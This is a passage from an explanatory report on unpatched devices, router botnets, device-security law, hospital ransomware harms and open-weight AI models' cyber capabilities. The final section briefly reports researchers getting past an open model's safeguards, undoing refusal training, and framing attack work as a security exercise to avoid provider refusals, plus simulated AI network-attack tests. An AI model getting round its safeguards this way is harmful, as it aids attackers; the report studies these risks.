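Elsewhere, hospitals still rely largely on voluntary goals. *Cyber Safety Is Patient Safety* (2026), from the health department's emergency preparedness agency, ASPR, lists timely patching and an equipment inventory among the measures that reduce risk the most. The South Carolina pilot is due to end in April 2027, and the national cyber director's office has not said what will happen after that.

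## Abandoned devices and flaws no update can reach

Many machines never get fixed because no manufacturer is left to provide a patch or because no patch could work. By contrast, a hospital with an old scanner can at least press the manufacturer for a patch.

### Why some flaws stay open for good

A device may go unpatched for four main reasons. The maker may have ended support or gone out of business. The device may have no way to receive an update. It may be unclear which products contain the flawed component. Or the flaw may be in a part of the chip that nobody can rewrite.

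TP-Link's *Security Advisory for CVE-2023-50224* covers a flaw in 36 models of router and wireless access point, nearly all past their end of support. The flaw lets an attacker with access to a router's local network read the passwords stored in the router. Seven models have a patch, four have one for some hardware versions only, and 25 have none. TP-Link attributes the missing patches to limited hardware, old software and a lack of old units to test on.

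Judging by the dates in the patches' file names, TP-Link produced fixes for five of these models in the second half of April 2026, shortly after the US government announced that Russian spies were using the flaw. A maker with a strong enough reason can sometimes fix a product years after abandoning it. Makers usually end support for commercial reasons, and only sometimes because of technical limits.

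The Medtronic insulin pumps recalled in 2019 belong to the second group, since no update could fix them. An attacker would have needed radio equipment and to be near the wearer. Attackers can also put a device into this group. The FBI's *AVrecon Malware-Infected Routers Exploited as Residential Proxies by SocksEscort* (2026) describes criminals who replaced the firmware on some routers with a version that silently disables updates. The FBI calls these devices "essentially permanently infected".

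Unknown components are most common in TCP/IP stacks, the software that lets a device communicate over a network. Makers of embedded systems seldom write their own. Forescout's *AMNESIA:33* described 33 flaws in open-source stacks and estimated that they affected more than 150 vendors and millions of devices. Forescout could not be more exact because developers had copied and altered the code, combined its parts in different ways and included it in undocumented subsystems.

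Forescout's *How Embedded TCP/IP Stacks Breed Critical Vulnerabilities* adds that a fix to the original stack may never reach the firmware of every product built on it. Owners need a list of affected products, or at least a maker who has one, to know whether their devices are affected. An attacker who can reach an affected device over a network doesn't need the list, because a program can try the exploit on every device it finds.

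Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) concerns a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project on which most server firmware is built. Anthropic helped to patch the flaw but warned that the fix could take months to reach machines in use. It may never reach servers that their makers no longer support.

In September 2019, a researcher called axi0mX published checkm8, one of the best-known chip flaws. It is in the first code that an iPhone runs when it starts. Apple stores this code in read-only memory to protect it from malware, so no software update can fix the flaw. It affects iPhones from the 4S (2011) to the iPhone X (2017).

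To use checkm8, an attacker has to connect the phone to a computer by cable. The effect ends when the phone restarts. The exploit doesn't reveal the owner's passcode by itself, and from the iPhone 5s onwards a separate part of the chip protects the passcode. So checkm8 is useful to police with a seized phone, or to someone who can borrow a phone for a few minutes, but not to a remote attacker. Apple's newer chips don't have the flaw, so the flaw will disappear as people discard their old phones.

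No update can fix checkm8 or the Medtronic pumps, yet both are much less useful for mass attacks than the TP-Link flaw, which TP-Link has fixed on some models. Whether a flaw can be fixed is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. An attacker who can reach a device over the internet can attack thousands of them with almost no extra effort, while one who must hold or stand near a device has to start again with each victim.

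### From shop to botnet

The TL-WR841N is a cheap TP-Link home router that has been through many hardware versions. A typical owner plugs it in, sets a wireless password and never opens its settings page again. TP-Link issues updates while it supports the router, but the owner has to find the right file, download it and install it by hand. None of the models in TP-Link's advisory can update automatically.

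Support then ends, usually without the owner noticing, because the router keeps working as before. Two versions of the TL-WR841N and several versions of two similar models lost support between 2010 and 2018, according to TechRadar's *These popular TP-Link routers could be facing some serious security threats*. Researchers kept finding flaws in them. One flaw, with a 2023 identifier and a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, was later added to the KEV catalogue. TP-Link was not going to fix it, so CISA gave federal agencies until 7 July 2025 to remove the routers.

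Households had no such deadline. In March 2026 the FBI listed the WR841N among the 20 models most often infected with AVrecon, malware that criminals had installed on routers and cameras in about 163 countries. The criminals scanned the internet for devices with known flaws and added the ones they hijacked to a botnet, a network of devices under common control. AVrecon could attack about 1,200 models from seven makers, and its operators could easily add exploits for more.

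The criminals sold access to the routers through a service called SocksEscort. A customer's internet traffic passed through somebody else's router and appeared to come from an ordinary home. This helps a fraudster log in to a bank account in another country, because the bank sees a local address and is less likely to block the login.

Installing the fix may not remove malware that is already on a router. On some models a restart clears it, but in at least one case the criminals' server detected the loss of the device and infected it again through the same flaw. On the models with altered firmware, neither restarting nor updating reliably removes the malware. Few home routers can run antivirus software, so the owner is also unlikely to learn of the infection.

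The FBI said about 369,000 devices had been compromised since 2020. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities Dismantle Global Malicious Proxy Service that Deployed Malware* gives the same number, but for internet addresses offered for sale. Home connections often change address, so one router may account for several of those addresses. The network was much smaller at any one time. In February 2026, SocksEscort listed about 8,000 infected routers, 2,500 of them in the United States.

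### Why owners have little reason to act

SocksEscort's customers mostly robbed people who did not own the routers. The Justice Department cites a New Yorker who lost $1 million in cryptocurrency, a Pennsylvania manufacturer that lost $700,000, and current and former members of the armed forces who lost $100,000 between them. Replacing their own routers would not have protected these victims, because the fraudsters used other people's.

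Spies have used old routers in the same way. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking* describes the KV Botnet, which a Chinese state-backed group, Volt Typhoon, used to hide the origin of attacks on American critical infrastructure. The botnet included hundreds of routers in American homes and small offices, and the vast majority were Cisco and Netgear models that their makers no longer supported. The company SecurityScorecard estimated that the botnet had compromised 325 of 1,116 unsupported Cisco routers of two models, or 29% (The Hacker News, 2024). Another Chinese group's botnet contained more than 200,000 consumer devices, according to the department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*.

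Suppose a new router costs R, the chance that criminals hijack the old one is p, and a hijacking costs the owner h and everybody else x. The owner saves money by replacing the router only if

p × h > R

but replacement is worthwhile for society as a whole if

p × (h + x) > R

If R is $50, p is 5% and h is $20, the owner would spend $50 to avoid an expected loss of $1. For society, the purchase pays off only if x is more than $980.

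x may not be that large for a typical router. The three losses the Justice Department listed come to $1.8 million, or about $5 for each address SocksEscort offered. Those are only examples, and the department put the total for Americans in the millions of dollars, but even $100 million would be about $270 per address. If we count only reported fraud, asking every household to buy a new router could cost more than it saved.

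The true harm is probably much larger than the reported fraud. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Botnet Dismantled in International Operation, Russian and Kazakhstani Administrators Indicted* describes two similar services, Anyproxy and 5socks, which used older routers and charged $9.95 to $110 a month. Prosecutors believe the four men accused of running them took in more than $46 million. Customers presumably expected to make more than they paid, often at someone else's expense. The figure also leaves out espionage and preparations for attacks on power and water systems, which are hard to price.

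Relying on owners has a further problem. If one household replaces its router, the botnet's operators can take over another, so x hardly falls. Replacing routers helps only when enough people do it for targets to become scarce.

Owners are sometimes victims too. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network* describes how the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, had been breaking into TP-Link routers since at least 2024. A router tells the laptops and phones connected to it where to look up website addresses. The GRU changed this setting on many of the routers to send these lookups to its own servers, and collected passwords and emails from some of the routers' users.

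The GRU took over routers indiscriminately, then searched their traffic for people in government, the military and critical infrastructure. Most owners were of no interest to it, but someone working from home for a defence ministry could expose the ministry through a router the ministry had never seen. The FBI's *Russian GRU Exploiting Vulnerable Routers to Steal Sensitive Information* (2026) suggests that employers offer staff incentives to replace outdated equipment used for remote work. It also notes that the GRU could read encrypted traffic only if the user clicked through a browser warning, so users who heeded the warning had some protection even behind a hijacked router.

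Microsoft identified more than 200 affected organisations and 5,000 consumer devices, according to iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies*. On some of the routers, the GRU used the flaw described in TP-Link's advisory. That flaw has a severity score of only 6.5 (medium), so organisations that patch the most severe flaws first would reasonably have left it for later.

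Internet providers can reach owners more easily than governments can. After the American provider Spectrum alerted customers to the flaw, TP-Link (2026) told them that the most effective step was to replace an affected router with a supported one. This advice is correct, but the company that stopped fixing the product may also sell its replacement.

### Forescout's test of AI on embedded software

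Attackers have needed few new flaws to build these botnets because old routers already have many known ones. Industrial controllers, medical equipment and building systems have had much less attention, partly because specialists need a long time to study their software. On 12 November 2026, Forescout published a study of how much AI had reduced that time. Geller (2026) reported on the study the same day in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*.

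The researchers examined ten TCP/IP stacks. Seven had been part of Project Memoria, the series of investigations in 2020 and 2021 that produced *AMNESIA:33*. Another study in that series found nine flaws affecting more than 100 million devices, according to Forescout's *Vulnerability Research*. The new study therefore covered some of the most widely used code in embedded systems, and some code that experts had already searched.

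Pogorelec (2026), in *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices*, describes how the system worked. Ordinary scanning tools first flagged code that resembled known kinds of mistake. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models then judged whether an attacker could reach and exploit each piece of code. Finally, the system tried to run the software and trigger the fault, and the researchers could step in to guide it.

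| Stage or measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Initial findings | 362 |
| Candidates after removing duplicates | 312 |
| Confirmed flaws | 99 |
| Flaws not previously known | 66 |
| Automated analysis | about 10 hours |
| Validation | about 80 hours |
| Cost of running the models | about $1,200 to $2,300 |

Fifty-two percent of the new flaws were of high or critical severity. Siemens has confirmed that some of its controllers for heating, ventilation and other building systems are affected, and other makers are still checking.

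At these prices, finding each new flaw cost $18 to $35 in model use. If the 80 hours of human validation cost $100 an hour, the total would be roughly $10,000, or about $150 for each new flaw. That is still cheap for a serious flaw in software used in many products.

Forescout compared the 90 hours with roughly nine months of manual analysis during Project Memoria. Nine months of full-time work by one person is about 1,450 hours, or 16 times as long, and the gap would be wider if several people had worked through those months. But Project Memoria covered 14 stacks and the new study only ten, and the researchers had already learned a great deal from the first project.

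The researchers built much of that experience into the system. They used their earlier findings to create 32 scanning rules, which they reviewed and refined before the test. They also prepared environments for running the software and improved the agents' instructions. The 90 hours and $2,300 don't include this work. Someone without years of experience in embedded software would have needed longer to prepare and might have found less.

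Validation mattered just as much, because testing and review confirmed fewer than a third of the 312 candidates. A defender who wants to fix everything has to examine all of them, at an average of about 15 minutes each, while an attacker can stop at the first one that works. The attacker would still have to turn that flaw into an exploit for a particular device, which could take much more work.

Claude is a closed model, so the study doesn't establish that someone could get the same results with an open-weight one. However, Forescout used generally available versions of Claude. According to *AI cuts networking flaw hunting to 90 hours* (Sugue, 2026), these stacks are common in operational technology, medical equipment, and household devices.

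The tool also worked on finished programs whose source code was unavailable. This matters for abandoned products because the source code may have disappeared with the company, while anyone can still buy the device second-hand and study it. When a product is still supported, making flaws easier to find helps both attackers and defenders, since the maker can find a flaw first and release a patch. When the maker has gone, nobody can fix the flaw. Owners who hear of it can disconnect the device or add protection around it, but those who don't are worse off as soon as the details become public.

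Shevlane and Dafoe made a similar argument about research on viruses that are hard to vaccinate against. But keeping a flaw in an abandoned product secret offers only partial protection, because someone else may find it for a few thousand dollars. A reasonable middle course is to name the affected products so that owners can act, but withhold details that would save attackers work.

### What the law requires

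The European Union has gone furthest in requiring makers to support what they sell. Its Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most products with software that can connect to a network or another device. Medical devices and cars have their own rules. Under the dates in the Act as adopted, makers' duty to report flaws that attackers are exploiting began on 11 September 2026, and their main duties begin on 11 December 2027.

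From then on, a maker must provide security updates for at least five years, unless people can be expected to use the product for less time. The support period should be longer for products that people are likely to use for longer, and the Act's preamble gives routers as an example. Buyers must be able to see the month and year when support will end. Where it makes sense for the product, security updates should install automatically by default, with an option to turn this off.

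The support duty doesn't apply to a product that reached the market before 11 December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies it afterwards. The reporting duty does cover older products, so a maker may have to tell the authorities that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a router from 2019 but not have to fix the flaw. A company that closes has to warn its customers, but the Act can't require patches from a company that no longer exists.

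Britain's product security rules, in force since 29 April 2024, are weaker on this point. They ban easily guessed default passwords on consumer devices and require makers to publish a way to report flaws and the minimum period for which they will provide security updates. They do not say how long that period must be, so a maker can promise two years of updates and comply, as long as it publishes that promise. This helps careful shoppers but does nothing to protect people attacked by a botnet, who had no part in choosing the hijacked routers.

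The American rule takes the opposite approach and deals with equipment already in use. In February 2026 CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to get rid of unsupported edge devices, such as routers and firewalls. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026) counts a device as unsupported when its maker no longer monitors it for defects or issues patches for it. Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* sets out the timetable:

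- at once, update supported devices that are running old software, if this won't disrupt essential work
- within three months, identify the devices on CISA's list of unsupported equipment
- within a year, replace those whose support has already ended
- within 18 months, remove all the unsupported edge devices they have identified
- within two years, have a permanent process for spotting devices that are about to lose support

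Agencies were due to finish their inventories in May 2026, and the first deadline for replacements is in February 2027. CISA cannot fine an agency that misses it, but it tracks progress with the White House budget office. CISA had taken a narrower step in September 2025, when it told agencies to disconnect unsupported devices in two families of Cisco security equipment that attackers were exploiting.

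The directive is useful mainly because it makes agencies act before old equipment wears out, but it binds only federal civilian agencies. HSToday's *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Strengthen Edge Device Security* reports that CISA's acting director encouraged other organisations to do the same, but this is unlikely to have much effect on people who don't know what firmware is.

### How long old devices outlast a new rule

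Suppose people buy routers at a steady rate, and G(a) is the chance that a router is still in use a years after its sale. If the average router lasts L years, then t years after the European rule starts, the share of routers in use that predate it is

(1/L) ∫ₜ^∞ G(a) da

The integral adds up all the routers older than t years, and dividing by L gives their share of the total. That share depends heavily on how much lifetimes vary. This table assumes an average lifetime of eight years. In one column every router lasts exactly that long, and in the other owners have the same chance of replacing a router every year, whatever its age.

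| Date | Every router lasts eight years | Same chance of replacement every year |
|---|---|---|
| December 2032 | 38% | 54% |
| December 2037 | 0% | 29% |
| December 2042 | 0% | 15% |

The eight-year average is a guess, and the truth probably lies between the two columns. The first column is certainly too optimistic. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Proxy Services Exploiting End of Life Routers* (2025) still warned owners about routers from 2010 or earlier, which were then roughly 15 years old or older. It also describes a new variant of TheMoon, router malware first discovered in 2014. The second column is probably too pessimistic about very old routers, because hardware fails and eventually stops working with new internet services.

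Even after older devices have gone out of use, a five-year minimum for support leaves many devices unsupported. If makers offered exactly five years of support and routers lasted eight years on average, 38% to 54% of the routers in use would be unsupported at any time. With ten years of support, the range would be 0% to 29%. The Act's requirement to match support to expected use could therefore matter more than the five-year minimum, but only if regulators enforce it.

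Botnet operators also care much more about the number of routers they can reach than about the share. If 100 million routers were in use in 2042 and 1% of them predated the rule, that would be a million devices. If attackers could break into one in a hundred of those, they would have 10,000, more than the roughly 8,000 SocksEscort had on sale while running a profitable business.

Some makers will probably extend longer support to every country where they sell the same model, because maintaining two versions of the firmware costs more than maintaining one, but they do not have to. A criminal who wants to impersonate an American bank customer needs an American IP address, so having fewer infected devices in European homes would not stop the fraud.

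## Protection and recovery without a patch

An attacker has to reach a flawed machine to exploit it, and owners can often repair the damage afterwards. A hospital, for example, can move an unpatchable scanner to a private network and keep copies of its images. This is a serious objection to judging cyber risk by the number of unpatched machines.

A compensating control protects a flawed machine without removing the flaw. Unlike a patch, which removes one flaw, it can also protect against flaws that nobody has found yet. For example, if strangers can't reach a machine, they can't exploit any of its flaws.

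### Separating networks

An office laptop contacts thousands of addresses, while a pump controller or a scanner may need only three or four. Lee (2026), in *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities*, argues that this predictability makes such equipment easier to protect. The owner can put it on a small private network and allow connections only from the few machines it works with. Malware on a receptionist's computer then has no direct path to the equipment.

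To set this up, staff need to know what equipment they have and which connections it uses, including any it makes only once a quarter. Someone also has to update the rules whenever a server moves or a contractor changes.

Separation often fails because people take shortcuts. Lee describes temporary links, installed to transfer data or make a quick repair, that become semi-permanent. Even an air gap (complete disconnection from other networks) seldom lasts without strict discipline. Lee gives no figures for how many break-ins separation prevents, and writes for Cisco, which sells firewalls of the kind the article recommends. But the principle is sound, since NHS trusts could have kept WannaCry out with their firewall settings alone.

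### Virtual patching

A filter in front of a flawed machine can inspect incoming traffic and discard anything that looks like a known attack. Security companies call this virtual patching, although the flaw remains. The machine doesn't have to restart and its maker doesn't have to approve anything, so a filter can start working as soon as somebody writes a rule for the flaw.

Those rules often arrive late. For 33 flaws in the KEV catalogue, *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) found that a public exploit came out a median of 22 days before the first published rule for detecting it. The paper presents a program that writes rules from public exploits and tests it on 45 flaws. The rules detected exploits for 43 of the flaws, but for 31 of those 43 they produced only leads for an analyst to follow up. The rules also search records of past traffic, so they can reveal an attack but not block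 it.

Miggo, a security company that promotes AI-tailored rules, reports that default web firewall rules missed 52% of the relevant exploits across more than 360 flaws, and that firewall makers took 41 days on average to publish a rule for a specific flaw. If the vendor's figures are roughly right, rules for specific flaws would have come much too late for the victims of the 2026 PaperCut attacks. The main campaign began on 1 September, five days after PaperCut published its advisory.

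Filters can also miss rewritten attacks. *WAFFLED* (2025) tested this, counting an attack as a success only if it got past the filter and the website's software then read it correctly. Defenders can instead allow only traffic that resembles normal use, which *WAPP* (2026) tested for websites. This should suit industrial equipment even better because its normal traffic varies so little, but an incomplete list of allowed traffic will block legitimate work.

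Despite these weaknesses, Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023), in *The CVE Wayback Machine*, concluded that organisations underuse traffic inspection as a defence against attacks on critical flaws. A filter that stops half of all attacks is worth having on a machine with no other protection.

### A scanner behind a filter

Suppose a hospital has a CT scanner whose computer runs a version of Windows that no longer gets fixes. The hospital has 2,000 other computers, but the scanner needs to communicate with only three: the server that stores its images, the appointments system and the manufacturer's service computer. The hospital installs a firewall that lets only those three connect to the scanner and discards traffic that matches known exploits.

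| Attack | What happens |
|---|---|
| A known exploit, sent from an office laptop | The firewall blocks it because the laptop may not connect |
| A known exploit, sent from a hijacked image server | The filter recognises it and blocks it |
| The same exploit, rewritten so that the filter doesn't recognise it, from the image server | It gets through |
| An exploit for a newly found flaw, from the image server | It gets through |
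| An ordinary command, sent by an intruder using the service computer | It gets through, because it looks legitimate |
| Malware on a USB stick that somebody plugs into the scanner | It never crosses the firewall |
| Ransomware on the image server | The scanner is unharmed but has nowhere to send its images |

Suppose also that each computer has a 0.1% chance of being taken over by an intruder in a given year, independently of the others. Without the firewall, the chance that an intruder takes over at least one machine that can reach the scanner is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86%. With only three machines allowed to connect, the chance falls to 0.3%.

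The 0.3% is too optimistic, because intruders move between computers and the image server is an obvious target. If an intruder anywhere in the hospital has a one in ten chance of reaching the server, the risk is about 9%. A filter that stops half of the remaining attacks lowers the risk to about 4%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how imperfect controls can greatly reduce a risk if they fail for different reasons. The scanner's safety now depends on how well the hospital looks after the image server, which it can patch.

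### Taking devices off the internet

The best measured result comes from American waterworks. Censys' *Turning Off the (Information) Flow* reports that in October 2024 the company found nearly 400 control screens for water facilities on the public internet. Anyone with a browser could view 264 of them, and could operate another 40 without a password.

Censys doubted that the utilities would respond to a warning from a company they didn't know, so it gave the list to the screens' manufacturer and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Within nine days, 24% of the open systems were secure, and within about a month, 58% were. By May 2025, fewer than 20 of the more than 300 systems were still open.

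There was no comparison group, so some of the systems might have gone offline anyway, but a fall this large and fast is unlikely to be a coincidence. Censys also checked that the systems had not moved to a new address. Conditions were unusually good, though, because all the screens used the same software, so one manufacturer could help every customer, and a government agency followed up with the utilities one by one. The water sector has tens of thousands of utilities, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and the hackers linked to Iran still found exposed controllers to attack in 2026.

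Taking a device off the internet blocks attackers who scan for targets, but it doesn't stop an intruder who has already entered the network another way. Staff who relied on remote access also need a safe substitute, which will have flaws of its own.

Of these measures, only replacing the device removes the flaw. Replacement requires money and a suitable new device, which will eventually lose support too. For this reason, some laws now set deadlines for replacement.

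### Botnet clean-ups and internet providers

Owners of hijacked home routers rarely do any of this, so governments have sometimes acted for them. In December 2023 an American court allowed the FBI to send commands to hundreds of routers in Volt Typhoon's KV Botnet. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the FBI deleted the malware and blocked the routers from communicating with the machines that controlled the botnet. The FBI had tested the commands on the relevant router models, and it arranged for the owners to be notified.

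The flaws remained, since most of these routers no longer received updates. The protection was also temporary, because restarting a router undid the FBI's changes and left it open to reinfection. Restarting is a standard remedy for this malware, which exists only in the device's working memory.

The hackers fought back almost immediately. *KV-botnet*, by Black Lotus Labs at the American internet provider Lumen, reports from traffic on Lumen's network that the botnet's operators contacted 3,045 devices around the world between 8 and 11 December, including about a third of all the Netgear ProSAFE firewalls online. They had previously been hijacking just over 100 devices a month. Lumen put the reinfection rate at 21%, because 630 of the 3,045 devices had contact with the hackers' server on more than one day. That measure is indirect, and the FBI had not cleaned all of the devices, so it doesn't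 show what share of the cleaned routers the hackers recovered.

Lumen also discarded all traffic to the botnet's control servers. An internet provider can do this for every customer at once without touching their routers, but it has to know the servers' addresses. Lumen blocked the main servers on 12 December, but a backup set stayed active until at least 3 January. After Lumen blocked those too, no new ones appeared that month, and it judged the main part of the botnet to be dead.

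A sister network called JDY, which searches for targets, shrank from about 1,500 devices to 650 by January 2024 but had recovered to more than 1,500 by mid-2026, according to *Expanded JDY IoT and SOHO botnet enables rapid vulnerability exploitation* from Lumen's Black Lotus Labs. It once consisted entirely of two Cisco models, but by then it included equipment from at least seven makers. Because most of the devices are in the United States and many are in homes, their traffic looks ordinary, and lists of suspicious addresses do little to stop it.

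In November 2024 SecurityScorecard said Volt Typhoon was rebuilding the KV Botnet and had breached nearly 30% of certain Cisco routers in just over a month, according to SC Media's *Dismantled Volt Typhoon botnet’s restoration underway*. This appears to contradict Lumen, but SecurityScorecard also called the botnet "JDYFJ", so it may have been counting the part that Lumen agrees survived.

The clean-up therefore did real damage to one operation but did not make the routers safe for long. The FBI's 2026 operation against Russian military intelligence went a little further. It restored the settings the spies had changed on the TP-Link routers and blocked their original way in, though the owner can still undo this with a factory reset. The spies also stole passwords and the tokens that keep people logged in, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Users can change the passwords and cancel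 the tokens, but they cannot undo the theft of their emails.

### What backups can restore

After a ransomware attack, an organisation can restore its files without paying if it has recent copies that the attackers can't reach. Staff also need to have practised restoring from backups, because rebuilding hundreds of servers in the right order is difficult. A restored machine still has the same flaw, so the attackers can come back unless somebody patches or isolates it.

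Many hospitals recover quickly. In their working paper *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay found that the number of patients treated at American hospitals fell by 17% to 25% in the first week of an attack and returned to normal within two to three weeks. They estimated that an average hospital lost between 0.5% and 1% of its annual revenue, not counting the cost of investigations and lawyers. That loss is painful for hospitals with thin profit margins, but most could survive it.

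Backups do not prevent the harm caused by stolen data. After an attack on Lehigh Valley Health Network in Pennsylvania, criminals published intimate photographs of breast cancer patients. In Finland, a hacker blackmailed psychotherapy patients with their own therapy notes, which contributed to one patient's suicide. Both cases appear in a review of 59 studies by Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026), *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*.

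Hospitals cannot always make up for delayed treatment. Straw and colleagues describe five cancer patients whose radiotherapy was interrupted by the 2021 cyberattack on Ireland's health service. Tumour cells can multiply during a gap in treatment, and finishing the course later may not fully compensate.

### Deaths in attacked hospitals

It is hard to tell whether ransomware kills patients, because hospitals turn some people away during an attack and the rest may be sicker than usual. In the published version of *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) avoided much of this problem by studying patients who were already in hospital when an attack began. They used records from Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The working paper covered 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021.

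They compared these patients with others whom the same hospitals had admitted in the previous five weeks and discharged before the attack. That comparison alone would be misleading, because people who are still in hospital on any given day tend to be the more seriously ill. So the researchers made the same comparison at hospitals that were not under attack, and subtracted the difference they found there:

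effect = (D₁ − D₀) at attacked hospitals − (D₁ − D₀) at comparison hospitals

D₁ is the share of patients present on the day of the attack who died in hospital, and D₀ is the share among those discharged earlier. The full calculation also adjusts for age, other illnesses and type of admission. The table's results come from the published paper's appendix, and the ranges follow from its standard errors.

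| Comparison hospitals | Average death rate | Increase in percentage points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar hospitals in the same state | 3.74% | 1.27 | 0.41 to 2.13 |
| Hospitals that suffered an attack later | 3.64% | 1.40 | 0.52 to 2.28 |

Relative to the average death rate, these are increases of 34% and 38%. Adjusting for differences between patients hardly changed the estimates, which suggests that an unusual mix of patients was not the cause. But when Neprash and colleagues left out the two largest attacks, the first estimate fell to 1.15 points and was no longer significant at the 5% level. The working paper's main estimate was only 0.77 points, also just short of significance. The evidence for some increase is fairly good, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

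The working paper found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some patients who died in hospital may otherwise have died soon after going home. The extra deaths may also have been real but hard to detect among the larger number that occur over a month.

Straw and colleagues report the researchers' estimate of 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients over the six years, about one a month. Both figures imply that roughly 5,400 of these patients were in hospital when an attack began. Applying the range in the table's first row to that number gives 22 to 116 deaths. Younger patients are mostly missing from the data, so the total for all patients was probably higher.

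The effect on nearby hospitals is less clear. Neprash and colleagues found no significant increase in deaths there. But Straw and colleagues cite a study of people whose hearts stopped outside hospital, which found that the share who survived in good neurological condition fell from 40% to 4.5% at hospitals near one that was attacked. The figures are imprecise because one area has few such patients during a single attack, but a short delay matters most for these patients.

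Evidence from WannaCry is weaker. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that infected English hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* found that hospitals affected by the attack scored about seven points worse on a mortality index for 2017. If the index average is 100, as is usual, a single week of disruption could produce this gap only by raising that week's deaths almost fivefold. It is much more likely that the affected hospitals already differed from the others.

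### The Synnovis attack

Statistical studies can't identify which patients an attack killed. Investigators came closer to doing so in London, after a June 2024 ransomware attack disabled the computers of Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for hospitals and family doctors.

King's College Hospital investigated a patient's unexpected death during the attack and found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result caused by the attack, according to a statement quoted by The Independent. This was the first known case in which health officials publicly confirmed that a cyber attack had caused or contributed to a death, according to Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025). The finding doesn't establish that the patient would have lived with a timely result. Officials also confirmed that 170 patients had suffered harm,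 The Independent reported.

After the cyber-attack on the supplier Synnovis, the two most affected hospital groups postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to NHS England's *Latest media statement on Synnovis cyber-attack*. For months, laboratories could not match donated blood to patients, so doctors used type O, which is safe for nearly everyone. This contributed to a national shortage of type O blood, which affected hospitals that had no connection with Synnovis.

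None of these hospitals could have prevented the attack by patching its own machines. They could have arranged for another laboratory to take over urgent tests, but spare capacity on that scale is expensive to maintain.

### Who can use these protections

Much of the claim that cyber harm is remediable still holds for an organisation with a capable security team, because it can use compensating controls where it cannot patch. It can isolate its old equipment, filter the remaining traffic and restore its systems within weeks if those defences fail. It will still have unpatched flaws, but few attackers will be able to use them.

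Money alone does not guarantee protection from ransomware. American hospitals that suffered ransomware attacks had average revenue of $361 million, compared with $222 million for those that did not, according to *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack*. Attackers may prefer victims who can pay, and bigger hospitals have more machines to defend.

The claim is much weaker for people who have nobody to set up these controls. A small waterworks may not know that its control screen is reachable from the internet until a government agency tells it. A household with an old router depends almost entirely on its internet provider for protection.

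Small hospitals have fewer staff to prevent an attack and fewer alternatives while they recover from one. Straw and colleagues cite research showing that the nearest hospital not under attack was four to seven times farther away for rural victims than for urban ones. A rural hospital may restore every file within three weeks, but a patient who has a stroke during that time needs treatment immediately.

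## What open-weight models change

The case that cyber risk from open-weight models is harder to reverse than people often assume runs as follows:

1. Nobody can withdraw a model's weights once its developer has released them.
2. A release gives more people the ability to break into computers.
3. Many flawed machines stay unpatched for longer than open models take to catch up with the best closed ones.
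4. So some machines will still be exposed when attackers get a new capability, however long a head start defenders had.

The fourth claim, that exposure outlasts any head start, is stronger than the third. It requires machines that nobody ever patches or otherwise protects. A machine patched after a year is exposed if open models catch up in six months, but a one-year head start would have protected it.

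### What a release makes permanent

A developer that releases a model's weights loses most of its ways to stop misuse. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says that the developer can no longer watch how people use the model, ban those who abuse it, or improve the safeguards when somebody gets around them. A model trained to refuse harmful requests will still refuse them after release, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily.

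Many people pay a company to run the model for them instead of downloading the weights. That company could refuse suspicious work, but this is currently a weak check. In the Firefox experiment described earlier, Ament and colleagues met no refusals from any provider, including Z.ai itself. They had presented the work as a security exercise, which an attacker could also do.

An old model becomes less useful to attackers once defenders have used a newer one to find and fix vulnerabilities in a program, because fewer remain for the old model to find. But it is just as useful against a machine whose software hasn't changed.

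### Who gains the ability to attack

A release adds to the danger only if it helps people do something they couldn't do before, or lets them do it more cheaply.

The leading open models have weak safeguards. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. None of these techniques worked against Claude with its safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found something similar in the previous version, GLM-5.2, whose safeguards allowed it to help build exploits.

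Running costs are a better reason for doubt. In April 2026 Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, guessed that a model as large as Mythos might need about 100 high-end chips, at some $10,000 a day. He argued in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that far more people could download such a model than run it. But an attacker can rent a small share of somebody else's chips. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models it tested.

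In the summer, lack of skill still limited attackers. AISI's main simulation is a company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did as well as Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real network could be harder to attack. A novice using GLM-5.2 would probably have needed help to finish. GLM-5.3, released two months later, is stronger, and the PaperCut campaign showed that a criminal can already hand much of an attack to agents running on a DeepSeek model.

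### Adaptation buffers

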